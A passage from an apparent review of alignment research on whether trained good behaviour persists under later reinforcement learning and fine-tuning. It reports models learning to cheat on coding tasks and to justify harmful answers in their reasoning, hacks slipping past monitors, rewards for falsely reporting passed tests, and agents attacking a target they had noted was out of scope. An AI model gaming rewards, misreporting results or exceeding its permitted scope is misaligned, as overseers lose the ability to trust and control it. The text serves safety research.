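This protection disappears if training uses answers from elsewhere, and it weakens over longer runs. The experiments also don't isolate the role of pretraining. The 11 models differed in size, pretraining data and post-training, so any of these could explain why some resisted better.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded bad behaviour more directly. They first gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a character with five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The model learned these rules from documents, then from example answers, and finally from reinforcement learning with another model as judge. Because gpt-oss-20b had already been through post-training, the experiment tests how long a trained character lasts rather than an effect of pretraining.

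In one experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded models for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The models with the trained character had reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120. Continuing to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the increase further, but the rate still reached 65%. The rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the delay, because a model trained on the same character without that rule was delayed about as much.

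Before 92% of the models' harmful answers, their written reasoning still referred to their rules but included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a blade was "just a small weapon". Such arguments appeared before only 34% of the original model's harmful answers after the same training. So the trained character still affected how the models justified their answers but did little to prevent the harm. A monitor that reads the reasoning could detect these justifications.

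The second experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one benchmark rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with the trained character also learned to cheat. On another benchmark, monitors caught fewer of these models' hacks than of the original model's. But on short written tasks, which were unlike the training tasks, the models with the trained character still cheated about half as often as the original model.

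Khursheed and colleagues also found that the models' preference for certain cheeses mostly survived both kinds of training, while their preference for American companies often eroded. After the training on harmful requests, lying increased in the original model but barely in the others. The rewards seem to have overwritten the behaviour they targeted and left much of the rest in place. Explaining why the rules mattered made little difference, unlike in Chloe Li's experiments.

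These rewards were deliberately artificial, and they were applied to one model, with one round of character training per constitution. But Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards that conflict with a model's rules could be one factor in recent incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had noted in their reasoning that the target was out of scope.

Reinforcement learning can also produce the lasting effects that people hope to get from pretraining. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reported that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the training domains, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Khursheed and colleagues add that these models resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models given the same amount of other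 training. A developer deciding where to spend money on lasting good behaviour therefore has to compare safer pretraining with better rewards in later training.

### A difference that shows up only later

Two models can behave alike after post-training and still respond differently to further training. This matters for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Pretraining on Tice and colleagues' text about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment.

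Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how pretraining data affects the spread of misaligned answers from one subject to others. They built an artificial language with ten subjects and twelve tasks. Every prompt had two possible answers, which they labelled "aligned" and "misaligned", although neither was better in itself. They pretrained a small model, the size of GPT-2, on a mixture of the two, then trained it on only aligned answers for every subject and task. Finally, they fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one subject, and measured how much more often it gave misaligned answers to the same task in other subjects.

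On the hardest task, this increase went from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. A model that had learned the hard task from misaligned examples therefore remained more likely to return to misaligned answers in every subject, even after alignment training had covered them all.

Part of the increase could have come from the model learning more misaligned answers in the fine-tuned subject itself. Askin and colleagues checked this by dividing the rate of misaligned answers in other subjects by the rate in the fine-tuned subject. This ratio rose from 20% to 37%, so the misaligned answers did spread further beyond that subject.

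This is the clearest controlled example here of an effect of pretraining that outlasts alignment training, but the setup is far from a real language model. The "misaligned" answers were arbitrary patterns, their lowest share in pretraining was still about a third, and the experiment used no reinforcement learning. The result suggests that researchers should test persistence by training the finished models further, because the models' ordinary behaviour may not reveal the difference.

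### A test with a price

Properly testing whether the effects of pretraining last requires pretraining several models and putting each through every later stage, which is expensive. A proposal on Manifund, a website where researchers seek funding, includes a detailed cost estimate. The project would apply post-training methods, such as DPO and reinforcement learning, in the middle of pretraining and test whether the resulting behaviour lasts longer than when the same training comes at the end.

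The first stage would compare these methods with Model Spec Midtraining on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The second and much larger stage would work as follows:

1. Pretrain a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and save it after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of them.
2. Give each saved copy a short course of safety training by one of four methods.
3. Resume ordinary pretraining until every copy has seen all 500 billion tokens.
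4. Put all the copies, and a control without the safety training, through the same supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.
5. Give all of them a final round of preference training on safety, then test the models from before and after this round for harmful actions as agents, cheating, sycophancy and needless refusals.

The researchers would also fine-tune the best version in several ways known to weaken safety, and compare it with a model that had the same safety training after pretraining. They plan to do two pretraining runs with different random seeds and repeat post-training four times for each. This would be a considerable improvement on most of the midtraining experiments described above, which had a single run, although two pretraining runs are still few.

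Both stages together would take about 247,500 H200 GPU-hours, which would cost $742,500 at $3 an hour. Storage, travel and the use of language models as judges bring the total to $772,950. Using one pretraining seed would roughly halve the cost. A comment on the proposal approves it as a worthwhile direction but doesn't show that anyone has funded it.

Even with full funding, the project would leave the question about RLHF open, because it doesn't train a policy against a learned reward model. Its reinforcement learning uses 16,900 prompts with answers that a program can check, and its DPO stage uses preferences but no reward model. The project therefore couldn't show what happens if a reward model has inherited values from its own base model, or if the policy exploits the reward model.

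Adding RLHF would take a small part of the budget, even if it cost several times the estimate below. The second stage includes 160,000 GPU-hours for resuming pretraining but only 9,240 for 168 rounds of post-training, or about 55 hours each. If RLHF took as many GPU-hours per model, running it on all 168 would add less than $30,000 in computing costs, plus the cost of the human labels.

Every policy should first train against the same reward model, so that the policies differ only in their own pretraining. Researchers should then repeat the experiment with a reward that mistakenly favours some bad behaviour, such as claiming that a failed test has passed. They should measure the gap between the safer models and the control before post-training and after each RLHF run. If the gap were 30 points before post-training, 25 after RLHF with a sound reward and 2 after RLHF with the faulty one, the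 benefit of safer pretraining would mostly survive training with a sound reward, but developers couldn't rely on it to protect against a faulty one. If the gap stayed near 25 with the faulty reward too, safer pretraining would provide that protection.
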